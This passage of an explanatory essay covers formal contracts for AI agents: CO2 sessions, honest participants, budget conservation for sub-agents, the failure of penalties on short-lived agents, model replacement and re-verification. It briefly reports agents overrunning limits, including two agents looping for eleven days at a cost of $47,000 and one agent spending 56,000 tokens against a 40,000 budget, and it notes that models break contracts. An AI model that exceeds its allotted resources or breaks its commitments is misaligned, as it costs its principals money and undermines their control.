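4. The participants act within the session. Each action updates the contracts there, which determine who owes what next.

The broker includes only as many participants as the result requires. *Contracts in distributed systems* (Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino, 2011) gives the example of a seller who will ship if somebody pays, a buyer who will pay, and a third participant who offers to kiss a frog. The broker puts the first two in a session and leaves the third out.

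In CO2, the seller and the courier would share a session separate from the client's. An earlier calculus, in Bartoletti and Zunino's *Primitives for Contract-based Synchronization* (2010), also lets an outsider join a running session. They had in mind an electronic court that enters after a breach to provide the agreed remedies.

Separate sessions keep the claims apart, but they don't protect a seller that depends on others. In one of the 2012 examples, a seller promises proof of shipment in return for payment, and looks for a carrier only after the buyer has paid. If it finds no carrier, it is culpable, however hard it tried. The theory calls a participant "honest" only if it can always fulfil its duties "no matter what other participants do", as *Choreography Synthesis as Contract Agreement* (2013) puts it, so this seller is not honest in the technical sense.

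The seller could hire a carrier before promising anything, but the carrier might still fail. A better solution is to promise either proof of shipment or a refund, because the seller can make a refund on its own as long as it has kept the money and stops waiting for the carrier in time.

### Budgets for sub-agents

When an agent creates its own helpers, no outside party joins the contract, but the helpers can still do damage. Ye and Tan describe a research system with four agents and no budget or stopping rule. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

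An Agent Contract, in their framework, specifies seven things: the input, the required output, the agent's permitted skills, its resource limits, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. An agent that delegates work writes a smaller contract of the same kind for each delegate. The main rule is a conservation law. If B is the delegating agent's budget for some resource and b₁, ..., bₙ are the delegates' budgets, then

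b₁ + ... + bₙ ≤ B.

Suppose the seller's agent has 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure a model's work. It keeps 10,000 in reserve and divides the rest between two sub-agents in proportion to the expected difficulty of their tasks, giving 60,000 to one that looks for a courier and 30,000 to one that writes the invoice. If the first sub-agent finishes after using 45,000, the other 15,000 go into the reserve, which then holds 25,000 for unexpected problems, such as a courier that doesn't come.

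Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old:

| Task | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes code and another reviews it | 70 problems | 90% fewer tokens with a contract; 52.9% solved, against 60.0% without |
| Three agents research, analyse and report | 50 topics | The conservation law held every time; quality varied less than without contracts |
| One agent writes messages in a crisis | 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens with a contract, at similar quality |
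| One agent solves logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | 70% solved under the most urgent contract, 86% under the most generous |

In the coding test, average token use fell from 34,606 without a contract to 3,461 with one, but the runs without a contract varied enormously, so a few very long ones probably account for much of the difference. The contract also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six. The agents under contract solved five fewer of the 70 problems, which could be chance, but the sample is too small to show that the limits did no harm.

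The research test is the most relevant to delegation. The delegates' budgets never added up to more than the total, as expected, because a program checks the sum before issuing them. Actual spending is harder to limit because the system can count a call's tokens only when the call ends. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it.

These limits prevent waste but don't ensure that the lamp is delivered. If a sub-agent runs out of tokens halfway through booking a courier, its contract ends, but the shop's duty to the client continues. The budget therefore needs a reserve large enough for a second attempt.

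### Why penalties don't work on short-lived agents

Older theories of commitments assume that others can punish an agent for breaking a commitment. Ye and Tan argue that this assumption fails when an agent exists for only one task, because a fine or a bad reputation has no effect on a program that has already stopped running.

In the earlier calculation about repeated dealing, an agent with no next contract gives the future a weight of 0, so it complies only if it would gain nothing by breaching. Giving each agent a reputation doesn't help either if the shop can start a new agent under a new name.

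Ye and Tan replace punishment with a program that halts the agent when it reaches a limit. They also hold the agent that divided up the budget accountable and keep a record for auditors. But that agent may be short-lived too, and halting an agent does nothing for a client who is still waiting for a lamp. A penalty has to fall on someone who will still be there, usually the principal. Here the principal is the shop, which can lose a deposit or its reputation and which writes the instructions for its next agent.

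### Copies and new models

If the formal contract assigns duties to a role and the shop fills that role, the shop can start and stop agents without changing who owes what. In CO2, a duty also stays in the session after the program that took it on has ended, but someone still has to start another program and give it a record of the duty. For example, a new agent may have access to the signed order but not to the chat in which its predecessor agreed to include a bulb.

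Copies of an agent can also duplicate each other's actions. For example, two copies of the seller's agent might notice the same late parcel and both refund the client. The event-based model can't record the second refund, because it keeps events in a set, which can contain *refund* only once. CO2 allows several programs to run under one participant's name. If the contract is written as a process with permitted steps, the first refund uses up the step and the session blocks the second. This works only if both copies make refunds through the session. It also doesn't help when two copies sell the shop's last lamp in two different sessions, because each session is consistent by itself. The shop will then be culpable in one of them.

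The shop may replace its agent's model without changing any formula in the contract. The shop still owes the lamp, and the new model may sign with the same key. But the change can matter to a client that relied on the agent's past conduct, because the models that Sajja and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they broke contracts. To protect the client, the drafter can name the model in the contract and give the client a power to cancel if the shop replaces it.

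### Who has to agree to a change?

Symboleo allows a substitution only if the departing party, the new party and all the remaining parties consent. If the courier replaces the seller in the three-party sale, four parties have to agree, and any of them can block the change. The rule is reasonable because a promise from a bankrupt courier is worth less than the same promise from a solvent shop. But getting everyone's consent is slow, and the agent that negotiated for the client may no longer exist when a request for consent arrives. The request then has to go to the client or to another agent with authority to accept a new debtor.

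Subcontracting needs no consent unless the contract requires it. The client keeps its claim against the seller, but it may still object to a courier that learns its address. A drafter can add conditions, such as forbidding the courier to pass the job on without the seller's permission. The Californian electricity contract goes further and requires the other side's written consent before either party assigns its rights or obligations.

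### Checking the contract again

Some checks take little computation to repeat after a participant changes. In the event-based model, the clauses determine which events can happen together, regardless of who performs them. If the courier takes over the seller's clause unchanged, the largest configuration stays the same, and a program only has to check whether that configuration meets the courier's goals. It may not, because the seller wanted the price of the lamp, while the courier may want a delivery fee that the contract doesn't include.

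The contract needs a new check for conflicts because the courier has its own rules. If the courier refuses to carry glass, a contract that had no conflicts under the seller's rules now has one. As with the shop's fraud policy, only the side that knows the private rules can run this check.

*Clause-Reachability is Undecidable in Legal Contracts* (Delzanno, Laneve and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can always determine whether a clause will ever take effect, even in a small language with states and time limits. A tool can avoid this problem by restricting contracts to finitely many states, as SymboleoPC does, but then it can't handle contracts with no fixed limit on how many new participants can join.

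Verifying each participant once would take less work than verifying every new combination of participants. An agent that is honest in CO2's sense keeps its contracts whoever its partners are, so nobody has to check it again when a courier joins. *Verifiable abstractions for contract-oriented systems* (Bartoletti, Murgia and colleagues, 2015) shows that honesty is undecidable in general, but gives a method that never approves a dishonest agent. The method needs a formal description of the agent's program, and nobody has one for a language model. Before a shop lets a new model take over its open orders, it can only test the model on sample contracts, including some in which the courier fails.
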